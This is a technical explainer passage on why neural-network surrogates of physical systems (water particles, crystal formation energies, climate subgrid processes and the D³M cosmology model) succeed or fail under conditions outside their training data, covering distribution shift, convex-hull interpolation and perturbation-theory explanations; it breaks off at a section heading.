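# Generalisation beyond the training distribution in AI simulators

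## Learned simulators and the puzzle of unseen conditions

A learned simulator (also "emulator" or "surrogate") is a neural network that predicts how a physical system will behave. In conventional simulation, programmers take the equations for fluid flow or gravity, divide space and time into small pieces, and have a computer approximate the solution piece by piece. To build a learned simulator, researchers instead run the conventional simulation many times, or collect records of the real system, and adjust the network until its predictions match these examples. Such networks now forecast the weather, stand in for climate models and trace how matter clumped together over the history of the universe.

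Such a network is useful for predicting cases outside its examples, since the examples have already been simulated. How far it can generalise depends a great deal on how the new cases differ from those examples.

### A tank of water, one step at a time

*Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin et al., 2020) presents a learned simulator for water, sand and "goop", a thick, deformable material. The simulator represents a tank of water as thousands of particles. Each particle's state consists of its position, its five most recent velocities and a tag for its material. A graph network computes each particle's acceleration from its state and those of its neighbours, and simple arithmetic then gives the particle's velocity and position one time step later.

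The correct answers came from a reference simulation, which is the conventional, equation-solving program against which people train or check a learned one. A typical dataset held 1,000 simulated runs for training, each 300 to 2,000 steps long. Training repeats one small operation up to 20 million times. The computer picks random moments from those runs, lets the network predict the accelerations, and squares the difference from the reference:

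$$L(\theta) = \lVert d_\theta(x_t) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at time $t$, $a_t$ is the acceleration in the reference simulation, and $d_\theta$ is the network with its current weights $\theta$, which are its adjustable numbers. The computer then shifts the weights slightly to reduce $L$. Averaged over many examples, $L$ is the mean squared error. Some learned simulators predict the final state directly, without the intermediate steps, but they train in much the same way.

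A low mean squared error means agreement with the reference simulation, which is itself an approximation. Köhler's doctoral thesis, *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026), works through simple cases in which a network is closer to the exact solution than the program that generated its training data. This can happen when the form of the network offsets part of that program's error. These cases are a good reason to check what any reported accuracy was measured against.

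To simulate more than one step, the user repeatedly feeds the network's output back in as its next input, producing a rollout. During training every input is a clean state from the reference simulation, but in a rollout every input after the first contains the network's own small errors. These errors move the inputs away from anything in the training data, which leads to larger errors in later steps. Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues reduced the problem by adding a little random noise to the velocities during training, so that the network was also trained on slightly wrong inputs.

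Good single-step scores can therefore mislead. Thümmler and Kuroda (2026), in *When a neural surrogate cannot accelerate a solver*, compared fourteen networks for computing one part of a simulated stellar collapse, the exchange of energy between neutrinos and matter. After they adjusted for differences between network families, the error on stored test data had almost no relation to how many steps the simulation ran before it crashed (a rank correlation of −0.04).

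### Why people build them

The main reason to use a learned simulator is speed. A detailed simulation of climate or turbulence can take hours, days or months, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out, so it can't be run millions of times to find the best design or work out the uncertainty of a result. Köhler gives the example of an engineer who keeps altering a shape and needs a new simulation after each change; an automatic optimiser might need thousands. In cosmology, the most accurate kind of simulation takes around 300 hours of computing, while a learned one takes 30 milliseconds, according to the Simons Foundation's *The First AI Simulation of the Universe Is Fast and Accurate* (2019).

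Replacing part of a simulator with a faster network doesn't always speed up the whole program. Thümmler and Kuroda's network was 5.8 times faster per call than the solver it replaced, but the full simulation ran at about the same speed as before. The replaced block took up only 16.9% of the running time on the processor that determined the program's overall speed, so even an instantaneous replacement could speed up the program by a factor of only 1/(1 − 0.169), or about 1.2. This limit doesn't apply when a network replaces the entire time step, as in learned weather models.

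Speed matters most for runs that nobody has done yet, and many of those involve new conditions. Cosmologists do not know the exact make-up of the universe, so they compare the observed sky with thousands of simulated universes, each with somewhat different ingredients. An engineer may want to test a shape that doesn't exist yet, and a climate scientist may want to simulate a level of carbon dioxide that appears nowhere in the modern record.

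When there is enough computing time, the obvious approach is to run the slow simulation across the whole range of conditions and train on the results. But each further quantity that varies multiplies the number of slow runs, and the point of a learned simulator is to avoid those runs. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends a compromise, in which the user detects when a prediction lies outside the training distribution and runs the full simulator for those cases. Thümmler and Kuroda tried something similar, with a check that sent unfamiliar states back to the exact solver. The simulation had moved so far from the training data that the check sent back between 96.8% and 99.7% of states. The combined program was slightly slower than the original, since a check like this saves time only if most states are close to the training data.

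### What the training data cover

The training distribution is the probability distribution that the training examples came from. For one of the water datasets, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues randomised the position, volume and initial velocity of the water. The distribution covers these random starting conditions and all the states that follow as the water falls and settles.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. Under the exact definition in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), a point belongs to the support if every region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. If the random choices never fill a tank more than halfway, a tank that is three-quarters full lies outside the support, while one that is 49% full lies within it, even if such tanks are rare in the data.

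To find out whether a network has learned anything beyond its examples, researchers hold some data back from training and measure the network's error on that data. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. In the water experiments, the main held-out test used about 100 further runs whose starting states came from the same distribution as the training runs. A good score on this test is evidence that the network can predict splashes in half-full tanks, but it doesn't show whether the network can predict them in the three-quarters-full tank.

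The distribution can change between training and use in two basic ways. One is a change in $P(x)$, how often each input $x$ occurs. The other is a change in $P(y \mid x)$, the rule that links an input to its outcome $y$.

- In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. A network trained mostly on calm tanks has to predict violently shaken ones, in which water obeys the same laws.
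- In concept shift, $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. Someone moves the tank to the Moon without telling the network, and water in an identical starting position now falls more slowly.

The Moon example assumes that the strength of gravity is not an input to the network. If it is an input, the same physical change alters that input but not the rule, so the move to the Moon becomes a covariate shift.

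The distinction is hard to apply outside the support of the training distribution, because asking whether the rule has changed at some point requires knowing what the old rule was there. Chen and Xia show that the training distribution does not settle this for regions where it has no examples, since any rule is compatible with the data there. The laws of fluid flow do hold in a three-quarters-full tank, but we know that from physics, and the training data alone do not contain that knowledge.

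### Why the usual guarantee stops at the training distribution

Learning theory can prove that a rule that fits enough examples will also do well on new ones. The simplest proof is short and makes the limits of this guarantee easy to see.

Take a finite list of $N$ candidate rules, at least one of which is always right, and suppose that training selects any rule that fits all $m$ examples. Call a rule bad if it gives a wrong answer with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ on inputs from the training distribution. A bad rule gets one random example right with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and it gets all $m$ right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is no more than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $N$ bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives training is at most $N e^{-\varepsilon m}$. To push this chance below some small number $\delta$, it is enough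 to have

$$m \geq \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

examples. With a million candidate rules, about 1,850 examples suffice for 99% confidence that the selected rule is wrong at most 1% of the time. That is a remarkably good bargain.

Real networks need more elaborate theorems, because their possible rules do not form a short list and their errors come in degrees. The standard theorems still assume that the training examples and the later ones are drawn independently from one distribution. Without that assumption, the argument above fails. If the training tanks are all at most half full, a rule can be right about every such tank and absurd about fuller ones. It still counts as a good rule by the definition, because its error on the training distribution is zero, and more examples from that distribution will not eliminate it.

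Theorists have extended the guarantee to changed distributions. In the usual form, the error under new conditions is at most the old error, plus a measure of how far the inputs have moved, plus a measure of how much the rule linking inputs to outcomes has changed. Chen and Xia point out that the last term has no definite value once the new inputs fall outside the support of the training distribution. They instead pair new inputs with training inputs, mostly nearby ones, and compare the outcomes within each pair. Their method also requires that the model's output does not change too abruptly from one input to the next. The resulting bound can be estimated from data, but it becomes looser the further the inputs have moved. Estimating it also requires labelled examples from the new conditions, which users of learned simulators often lack.

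A network's behaviour in conditions its training data doesn't cover therefore depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever in the architecture, inputs or training favours one rule over the many others that fit the data. In one version of their water model, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues removed each particle's absolute position from the input and supplied only the distances and directions between neighbours. This version cannot learn a rule that depends on absolute location, whatever examples it is trained on.

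Inductive bias can also enter through the structure of the network. Köhler notes that the simplest convolutional layer combines the values at three neighbouring grid points, just as conventional programs do to estimate a rate of change in space, except that the layer's coefficients come from training. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have much less such physics built in. Köhler considers it an open question whether built-in physics still helps once a network is large enough and its data varied enough.

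### The puzzle as it stood in 2019

He, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Predict the Cosmological Structure Formation*, trained a network on simulated universes that all had the same cosmological parameters, such as matter's share of the total energy. The network then predicted the structure of universes with very different parameters with close to its usual accuracy.

The paper called this a "striking discovery". When the journal version came out in June 2019, Shirley Ho, a cosmologist at the Flatiron Institute in New York who co-wrote the paper, said in the Simons Foundation announcement, "Nobody knows how it does this." She compared the result to training image-recognition software on pictures of cats and dogs and finding that it could recognise elephants.

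The surprise was reasonable. A theorem about new draws from the same distribution does not apply to a universe with a different amount of matter, and a held-out test on more universes of the old kind would not have revealed the network's ability to handle one. But the lack of a guarantee did not mean the network would fail. Its input, a rough first estimate, already depended on the new parameters, which helped. It is also far from clear that a change in the amount of matter is comparable to a new species of animal.

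The result raises two questions that apply to learned simulators well beyond cosmology. The first is why a network trained under one set of conditions can give accurate predictions under another. The second is what would justify trusting a prediction when nobody has run, or can run, the reference simulation for the new conditions. He and colleagues could check their predictions because they had reference simulations for the new parameters.

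## What counts as a condition the model never saw

A tank of water can count as "unseen" because its starting waves differ by a few millimetres from those in any training run, or because it is on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. A network may predict the first tank well and the second badly. So a report that a learned simulator works in unseen conditions means little unless we know how those conditions differ from the training runs.

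### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose a network trains on simulated tanks that are between 10% and 50% full and shaken by a machine. In training, the machine shakes the shallow tanks either gently or hard, but the deepest ones only gently. A new tank can then differ from the training tanks in four ways.

- It can be a new sample from the old distribution, such as a gently shaken tank that is 37% full and has a starting wave that no training run happened to contain.
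- It can be a new combination of familiar values. A hard-shaken tank that is 50% full is an example, because the training data contain that depth and that shaking but never both at once.
- It can have a value beyond the observed range, like the three-quarters-full tank.
- It can follow a new rule, as on the Moon when gravity is not among the network's inputs.

A new sample involves no shift in distribution. New combinations and out-of-range values are covariate shifts, and a new rule is a concept shift. New combinations are easy to overlook, because checking one variable at a time won't reveal them, but they can be hard to predict. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) tested networks that compute the forces between atoms on new molecules. They chose the training data so that a network that had learned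 the physics should predict the forces in these molecules well. Errors were often ten times higher than on molecules from the training distribution.

Whether a condition counts as unseen depends on which variables we look at, as with gravity in the Moon example. In the 2018 cosmology result, the new parameter values were outside the training range, but the network's input may not have been. In *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, Subel and Zanna (2026) ran an ocean emulator under the climate of 6,000 years ago. The seasonal cycle was new, but at most 0.01% of temperature and salinity values fell outside the training range, compared with up to 0.7% in a warming run.

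Some test cases are already in the model's training data. *How good are universal MLIPs for alloys?* (2026) compares published networks that predict atomic forces on a large set of alloys, and looks up each alloy in each network's training data. The training data for four of the networks already included 48.1% of the alloys, while the data for five others included only 2.3%. Image benchmarks have a similar overlap problem.

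### Inside and outside the convex hull

A common way to make "beyond the training data" exact is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. A point $x$ lies in the hull of the training points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ if it is a weighted average of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \geq 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i = 1$$

With one variable, the hull is the interval from the smallest training value to the largest. With two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A prediction for a point in the hull counts as interpolation, and any other prediction counts as extrapolation. The deep, hard-shaken tank falls outside the hull even though each of its values is within range, so checking against the hull can detect new combinations, but it doesn't detect gaps in the training data. If the training tanks were all either 10–20% or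 40–50% full, a prediction for a tank that is 30% full would count as interpolation.

The definition has an odd consequence when there are many variables. Take $N$ training examples with $d$ independent variables, and draw one new example from the same distribution. On any single variable, the new value is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $N+1$ values, so it is the smallest or the largest with probability $2/(N+1)$. The chance that it stays within the training range on every variable is therefore

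$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N+1}\right)^{d}$$

With 1,000 examples and 1,000 variables, the chance that a new sample is in range in every variable is about 13.5%, so about 86% of ordinary new samples are out of range in at least one. The hull lies inside the box formed by these ranges, so even fewer samples fall in the hull. A state of the simulated water has far more than 1,000 variables.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, built a general argument on this effect. They start from Bárány and Füredi's 1988 theorem about points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ such points tends to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is below it. At $d = 100$ that threshold is about 11 trillion points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation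 (REx)* (2020) had already pointed out that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation in this sense even when training and test data share one distribution. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) treats the extreme case, in which variables outnumber examples. The hull then has no volume, so a new point will almost never land in it.

Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took three standard image collections and measured how many test images fell in the hull of the training images, using more and more of the pixels. The share dropped towards zero well before they reached the full image. They then repeated the test on features, the intermediate numbers a network computes from an image, using a network that produced 512 per image. With ten features chosen at random, at least 90% of test images were in the hull for each collection, but with thirty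 the share was 14% for handwritten digits and 1% or less for the two collections of photographs.

### Do networks therefore extrapolate?

Balestriero and colleagues define interpolation as prediction at points inside the convex hull of the training data. They argue that new points in high-dimensional data almost never lie in the hull, and that today's networks do well on them anyway. They conclude that these networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and that whether a point lies in the hull doesn't indicate how well a network generalises.

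The geometric argument is sound, but it depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, as the paper's own experiments on artificial data show. If a simulator takes only three or four settings as input, most of its new cases can fall inside the hull, so the distinction is still usable.

The networks do also perform well, but on test images from the same collections as the training images. Such images are new samples, the mildest of the four kinds. The evidence shows that a network can be accurate outside the hull, but gives no reason to expect accuracy on values that are out of range in the everyday sense.

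The definition is the weak premise, because whether a point lies inside the hull depends on the coordinates. Stretching or rotating the axes doesn't change which points are inside, but bending them can. For example, if a pendulum's training data contain the angles 0° and 90°, an angle of 45° is inside the hull, halfway between them. But programmers often describe an angle by its cosine and sine. The training points are then (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is the straight line between them, with its midpoint at (0.5, 0.5). The 45° position is at about (0.71, 0.71), which is off the line and so outside the hull. More data doesn't help, because all the points lie on a circle and no point on a circle is an average of others. Every angle missing from the training data therefore counts as extrapolation, however many angles the data contain.

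Balestriero and colleagues report a similar case, in which one hidden number generates all the data and new points still fall outside the hull. They take this to show that a simple underlying structure doesn't ensure interpolation. The case seems at least as good a reason to doubt that the hull, in those coordinates, measures novelty. They end by calling for better geometrical definitions.

Because a network's layers bend coordinates in this way, the distance between raw inputs may have little to do with the distance between the features on which the prediction depends. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for better coordinates inside small image classifiers whose last layer before the output had 128 values. Bonnasse-Gahot trained a second network to compress these values into a few numbers and reconstruct them,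 then fed the reconstructed values back to the classifier. Accuracy stayed almost unchanged with eight numbers, and sometimes with only four. In that compressed space, the vast majority of test images did lie in the training hull.

A wider bottleneck of 16 numbers gave a more useful result, because only about half the test images were in the hull and those inside could be compared with those outside. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the classifier would be right, and hull membership added little reliable information. This held for most of the networks in the study, though not clearly for the worst-performing ones.

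Compact spaces can also misrepresent which points lie among the others. Balestriero and colleagues used eight standard methods to flatten the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but in the resulting pictures some appeared to lie among them. Bonnasse-Gahot's check on accuracy reduces this worry, since the compact description evidently keeps what the classifier needs, but the positions within it could still mislead.

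### New elements with familiar features

*Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) examined models that predict a crystal's formation energy, the energy difference between a compound and its separate elements. The correct values came from three databases of quantum-mechanical calculations, the largest with about a million entries.

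Li and colleagues set up over 700 tests, each of which removed one whole group of crystals from the training data and used it as the test set. They grouped the crystals in six ways: by element, by row or column of the periodic table, and by three classifications of crystal symmetry. They compared five models. Random forest and XGBoost, both collections of decision trees, used hand-made descriptors. The other three were a neural network that used electron density, a graph network called ALIGNN, and LLM-Prop, a language model that reads a text description of the crystal. The researchers left LLM-Prop out of the largest sets of tests because of the computing it required.

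Most of the tests were easy. Li and colleagues scored them with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model no better than always guessing the test group's average. In one of the databases, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on 85% of the left-out elements and XGBoost on 68%. When they left out one detailed symmetry class (a "space group") at a time, ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on all of them. This is not very surprising, because a slight distortion can move a crystal into another symmetry class while leaving it almost unchanged.

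The hard cases were mainly compounds of hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. To find out what these had in common, Li and colleagues projected each model's features onto two dimensions and measured the density of training crystals around each test crystal. When magnesium was left out of training, 76% of magnesium compounds fell in regions that the training data covered well. When oxygen was left out, only 13% of oxygen compounds did, and $R^2$ was above 0.9 for those and close to 0 for the rest. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish "statistically" out-of-distribution test data, in which some attribute has a new distribution, from "representationally" out-of-distribution data, which lie outside the training region in feature space.

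Magnesium is easy because ALIGNN and the tree models receive each element as a set of attributes, such as its row, its column and how strongly it attracts electrons. An element missing from the training data can therefore still resemble familiar ones. The language model receives the element's symbol as text, which has no such built-in similarity, and it was the worst model on most of the left-out elements despite scoring well on ordinary tests.

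More training data helped only on crystals whose features the training set already covered. When Li and colleagues increased the number of hydrogen-free training crystals from 10,000 to a million, ALIGNN's error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) claimed in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* that large models show "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities", for example on crystals with more than four elements. But Li and colleagues found that 92% of such crystals lay in regions the training data covered well, and that accuracy improved gradually with more data instead of suddenly, so the example looks like interpolation.

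The map is the least secure part of the survey. It is a two-dimensional projection of a kind that can make points look closer to the data than they are, and the density of coverage did not track the error perfectly. The cause of the hard cases also remains partly uncertain. Li and colleagues traced the errors mostly to chemistry rather than crystal structure, and suggest that the elements involved relate to energy in a drastically different way. That would be closer to a new rule than to an out-of-range value, though the training data aren't enough to distinguish the two.

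Later experiments support this explanation. In *Materials representations organize transferable supervision for chemical extrapolation*, Xiao and Tadano (2026) deliberately changed which elements the training data covered. For each left-out element, they used the features of a pretrained network to rank the other elements by relevance, without using any formation energies. For copper, the top six were silver, gold, nickel, mercury, cadmium and palladium. They then removed compounds containing the top six from the training pool but kept the number of training examples at 10,000. The error rose by 0.10 to 0.11 electronvolts (eV, a small unit of energy) per atom. Removing six elements from further down the ranking changed it by less than 0.005 eV per atom, so predictions for an unseen element depend on specific neighbours in feature space. Xiao and Tadano also found that difficulty generally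 rises with the new element's share of the compound, so a single "left-out element" score mixes easy and hard cases.

Zhao and Li (2026), in *Element priors and target support shape chemical transfer in materials graph networks*, kept ALIGNN and the crystals the same and varied only how the input describes an element. With oxygen left out, the error was 2.83 eV per atom when each element had its own on-off switch, a coding that treats no two elements as similar. It was 0.92 when the network had no information about elements, and 0.75 or less with codings based on atomic number, the periodic table or chemical attributes. The same oxygen compounds were therefore much less familiar to the network under some descriptions than under others. Adding just ten structures containing the missing element brought the error below 0.2 for all six elements Zhao and Li tried, including hydrogen, oxygen and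 fluorine.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, read the field differently from Li and colleagues and call severe degradation "almost universally observed". Part of the disagreement is about the metric. A model can have a fairly high $R^2$ even when its error is more than double the usual size. On one family of crystal structures, ALIGNN had an $R^2$ of 0.86 but an error of 0.08 eV per atom, compared with 0.033 on ordinary test data. The tests also differ. Zhang and colleagues held out molecules with rare or extreme values of the property being predicted, so the outputs were new to the model. That is a harder test than a new element with ordinary energies.

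Their experiments also show that features change during training, so a distance in feature space applies only to the particular trained network in which it is measured. Adapting a pretrained network to a new task in the standard way improved accuracy over a network trained from scratch by 17.8% on ordinary test molecules, but by only 5.6% on the held-out extremes. The features of different kinds of atom had become less distinct. Continuing to train on the original task at the same time kept them distinct and raised the improvement on the extremes to 17.1%.

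### Putting a number on the shift

Often the question is how far a whole set of new conditions has moved, and not where a single point lies. One common measure is the energy distance, which Rizzo and Székely (2016), in *Energy distance*, define through average distances between random draws. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the old distribution $F$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the new distribution $G$, then

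$$D^2(F,G) = 2\,E\lVert X-Y\rVert - E\lVert X-X'\rVert - E\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

where $E$ means the average. The energy distance is the square root $D$, though some researchers use the name for $D^2$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In words, it compares how far apart the two groups are with how spread out each of them is.

Suppose that the training tanks had water depths of 2 and 10 cm, and the new tanks have depths of 6 and 14 cm. The four distances between the groups are 4, 12, 4 and 4, with an average of 6. Within the training group, the four ordered pairs (each depth paired with itself and with the other) have distances 0, 8, 8 and 0, with an average of 4, and the new group also gives 4. So

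$$D^2 = 2 \times 6 - 4 - 4 = 4, \qquad D = 2$$

Now suppose both new tanks have a depth of 6 cm. The average distance between the groups is 4, and the averages within them are 4 and 0, so $D^2 = 8 - 4 - 0 = 4$ again. The energy distance therefore does not distinguish this case, where both new depths are within the training range, from the first, where one of them is beyond it.

The raw value also depends on units. In millimetres, $D^2$ would be 40 for the same tanks, and with several variables the choice of scale determines which one dominates. Rizzo and Székely advise dividing $D^2$ by $2E\lVert X-Y\rVert$, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The result is 0.33 for the tanks at 6 and 14 cm and 0.5 for the two tanks at 6 cm, so the normalised shift is larger for the group that stays within range. Small samples are also a problem, because two random samples from the same distribution almost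 always differ a little. The usual remedy is to pool the two groups, split them at random many times, and count how often a split gives a value at least as large as the real one. This test can detect a shift, but it doesn't measure whether the shift will hurt the predictions.

On average, larger shifts tend to make predictions worse. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) trained 336 networks to stand in for small-scale processes, such as clouds, in a climate model. They trained each network on one season in one region and tested it on the other seasons. Because some seasons are harder to predict than others, they divided each error by that of a network trained on the test season itself. This ratio rose with the energy distance (in its $D^2$ form) across regions, seasons and network designs. For some outputs, however, the error did not grow with the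 shift, apparently because the overall distance can mask differences in the few variables that matter for those outputs. In other cases, the network trained on a different season did better than the one trained on the test season.

Stanley-Clamp and colleagues treat the seasons as covariate shift, since the laws of physics are the same in January and July. An energy distance between inputs can't detect a change in the rule linking inputs to outcomes. If someone moves the tank to the Moon and fills it exactly as before, the starting states are identical and their distance is zero. Detecting that change requires comparing outcomes too, which takes at least a few reference runs or measurements under the new conditions.

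## When the input already carries the new condition

For the 2018 cosmology network, physicists can check for a change in the rule without new reference runs. They can use the known equations for gravity in an expanding universe to work out how much the rule from input to output depends on the cosmological parameters. It depends on them very little, and the network's input explains much of its surprising ability to generalise.

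### From straight paths to curved ones

The network, the Deep Density Displacement Model (D³M), predicts how far each particle of matter has moved, by the present day, from its starting point on a regular grid. Its input is a cruder prediction of the same displacements, made with the Zel'dovich approximation of 1970. In this approximation, every particle keeps moving in the direction that the slight unevenness of the early universe first pushed it. This works well while the displacements are small, but fails where matter collects, because real particles fall into the growing clumps and orbit inside them, while particles in the approximation pass straight through.

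So D³M only has to correct the straight paths into curved ones. Siyu He and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of Zel'dovich inputs and simulated outcomes, and used 8,000 of them for training. Each pair covered a box about 600 million light-years across with 32 × 32 × 32 particles. The outcomes came from FastPM, a fast simulation that closely approximates a full one. The network had 15 convolutional layers and about 8.4 million weights.

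When the researchers used the density of matter instead of the displacements as input and output, they could not get comparable results. Different displacements can produce the same density once matter has clumped, so a density map leaves out information that the displacements contain.

The training universes all had the same share of matter, 0.3089 of the total energy, and the same primordial amplitude, which sets the strength of the initial unevenness. They differed only in where the random unevenness fell.

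### Errors in four other universes

He and colleagues then changed one parameter at a time, without retraining, and ran 1,000 test simulations for each new value. For comparison, they used second-order perturbation theory, a standard fast method that bends each straight path with one quadratic correction. The table gives two errors. The displacement error is the average size of the mistake relative to the true displacement. The three-point error is the error in a statistic that measures how matter clusters in triangles. This statistic is sensitive to structure that the Zel'dovich input mostly lacks.

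| Universe | Displacement error, D³M | Displacement error, second-order theory | Three-point error, D³M | Three-point error, second-order theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training setting | 2.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% | 7.8% |
| Amplitude × 1.8 | 3.9% | 15.5% | 3.9% | 24.3% |
| Amplitude × 0.2 | 3.6% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Matter density 0.5 | 3.8% | 15.2% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Matter density 0.1 | 2.5% | 4.3% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

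The displacement errors barely changed, and at a matter density of 0.1 the network did slightly better than in the universe it was trained on. The problem is easier at that density because matter clumps less, and even the error of second-order theory, which involves no training, fell by more than half.

The same comparison shows that the network did lose some accuracy under the new conditions. With the amplitude reduced to a fifth, the problem again became easier for second-order theory, but the network's displacement error rose from 2.8% to 3.6%. At that amplitude, second-order theory was more accurate than the network on the largest scales. When the amplitude was instead raised to 1.8 times the training value, the network's three-point error grew about fivefold, while that of second-order theory grew about threefold.

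He et al. did not train a second network at any of the new settings, so we can't tell how much of each error a network trained at that setting would also have made. Stanley-Clamp et al. made this kind of comparison for their climate networks.

### Why nearly the same rule works in all of them

The paper mentions that the Zel'dovich input depends on both parameters, but it doesn't work out how much of the result this explains. Perturbation theory, which physicists developed decades earlier for other purposes, gives most of the answer.

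The amplitude is the simpler case. It sets how uneven the universe is at the start and doesn't affect how gravity acts afterwards. Two universes with the same matter density and the same Zel'dovich displacements have the same outcome, even if they were generated with different amplitudes. In the terms used for the water tanks, a new amplitude is a pure covariate shift.

The displacements also change less than the amplitude does. The amplitude measures the power of the fluctuations, which is proportional to the square of their size, so multiplying it by 1.8 makes the displacements only √1.8, or about 1.34, times as large. Multiplying it by 0.2 makes them about 0.45 times as large. The initial fluctuations follow a bell curve, and the training boxes contained some 260 million particles, many of which had moved much more than 1.34 times the typical distance. So although no training box had displacements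 that large overall, nearly every individual displacement was within the training range. This may be why the rule the network learned still worked at the new amplitudes, though nobody has tested that explanation on D³M.

Matter density is more complicated because it affects both the input and the rule. It changes the pattern of the initial fluctuations and how much they have grown by today, and the Zel'dovich input includes both effects. It also changes how the paths bend. To see by how much, write a particle's present position $\mathbf{x}$ as its starting point $\mathbf{q}$ plus a series of ever finer corrections:

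$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{q} + \Psi^{(1)} + \Psi^{(2)} + \dots$$

The first term, $\Psi^{(1)}$, is the Zel'dovich displacement. It grows in proportion to a factor $g_1$, the linear growth factor. The second term grows in proportion to another factor, $g_2$, and Bouchet, Colombi and colleagues (1994), in *Perturbative Lagrangian approach to gravitational instability*, derived how the two terms are related:

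$$\nabla\cdot\Psi^{(2)} = \frac{g_2}{g_1^2}\,L\big[\Psi^{(1)}\big], \qquad L[\Psi] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\Psi_{i,i}\Psi_{j,j}-\Psi_{i,j}\Psi_{j,i}\right)$$

Here $\Psi_{i,j}$ is the rate at which component $i$ of the displacement changes in direction $j$. The details of $L$ matter less than the fact that it is a fixed recipe, with no cosmological parameter in it, and that it acts on the very field that D³M receives. Everything else about the cosmology is in the single number $g_2/g_1^2$. For a spatially flat universe with a cosmological constant, such as the ones in these tests, Bouchet and colleagues found

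$$\frac{g_2}{g_1^2} \approx -\frac{3}{7}\,\Omega_m^{-1/143}$$

where $\Omega_m$ is the matter density. An exponent of −1/143 is close to no dependence at all. The coefficient is −0.432 at the training value of 0.3089, −0.436 at a matter density of 0.1 and −0.431 at 0.5. Relative to training, it changes by 0.8% in one direction and 0.3% in the other. According to *Bayesian physical reconstruction of initial conditions from large scale structure surveys* (2012), the formula is accurate to better than 0.6% for matter densities from 0.01 to 1, so the changes are about as small as the formula's own error.

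To second order, then, a network that has learned the correct rule for one universe has very nearly learned it for the others. Raising the matter density to 0.5 mostly changes the inputs (a covariate shift) and only slightly changes the rule (a concept shift). In Shirley Ho's comparison with cats, dogs and elephants, the input was a rough sketch of the elephant, and the network had to fill in the detail.

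### Beyond second order

D³M is several times more accurate than second-order theory in the strongly clustered universes, so it must have learned corrections that the formula above doesn't cover. Bouchet and colleagues also give two third-order coefficients, which vary little with matter density, though slightly more than the second-order one. Each changes by about 2.4% between matter densities of 0.1 and 0.5.

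Adding more terms doesn't help inside dense clumps, where particle paths cross and the series breaks down. For those regions it is better to look at the full equation of motion. Nusser and Colberg, in *The Ω Dependence in the Equations of Motion*, showed that it becomes almost independent of the matter density if one measures time by the growth of structure instead of by a clock. With $D$ for the linear growth factor (the same quantity as $g_1$) and $\eta = \ln D$ as the time variable, the equation can be arranged as

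$$\frac{d^2\mathbf{x}}{d\eta^2} - \frac{d\mathbf{x}}{d\eta} = -\frac{3}{2}\,\frac{\Omega_m}{f^2}\left(\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{d\eta} + \nabla\varphi\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is a rescaled gravitational potential, which depends only on where the matter is, and $f$ is the rate at which $D$ grows as the universe expands. The cosmology enters only through the ratio $\Omega_m/f^2$. For a particle that moves exactly as Zel'dovich assumed, the left side is zero and so is the bracket on the right, so the value of the ratio makes no difference. It matters only to the extent that a particle departs from its straight path.

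In the early universe, matter dominated and the ratio was close to 1 whatever the matter density is today. Its values for different matter densities diverge later. With Bouchet and colleagues' approximation $f \approx \Omega_m^{5/9}$, the present-day ratio is about 1.29 for a matter density of 0.1, 1.14 for D³M's training value and 1.08 for 0.5. Many analytical calculations set the ratio to 1. *Angular averaged consistency relations of large-scale structures* (2013) notes that this becomes less accurate on small scales at the present day.

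The theory also predicts that a network trained on a single universe should go wrong in dense regions at late times. Nusser and Colberg found that the leftover dependence speeds up the growth of structure there. In their simulations, the density of matter became insensitive to the cosmological model once smoothed over regions slightly larger than a galaxy cluster. D³M's particles start about 19 million light-years apart, which is too coarse to show much of a cluster's interior, so its tests mostly left out the regions where the rule changes.

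### With and without the matter density as an input

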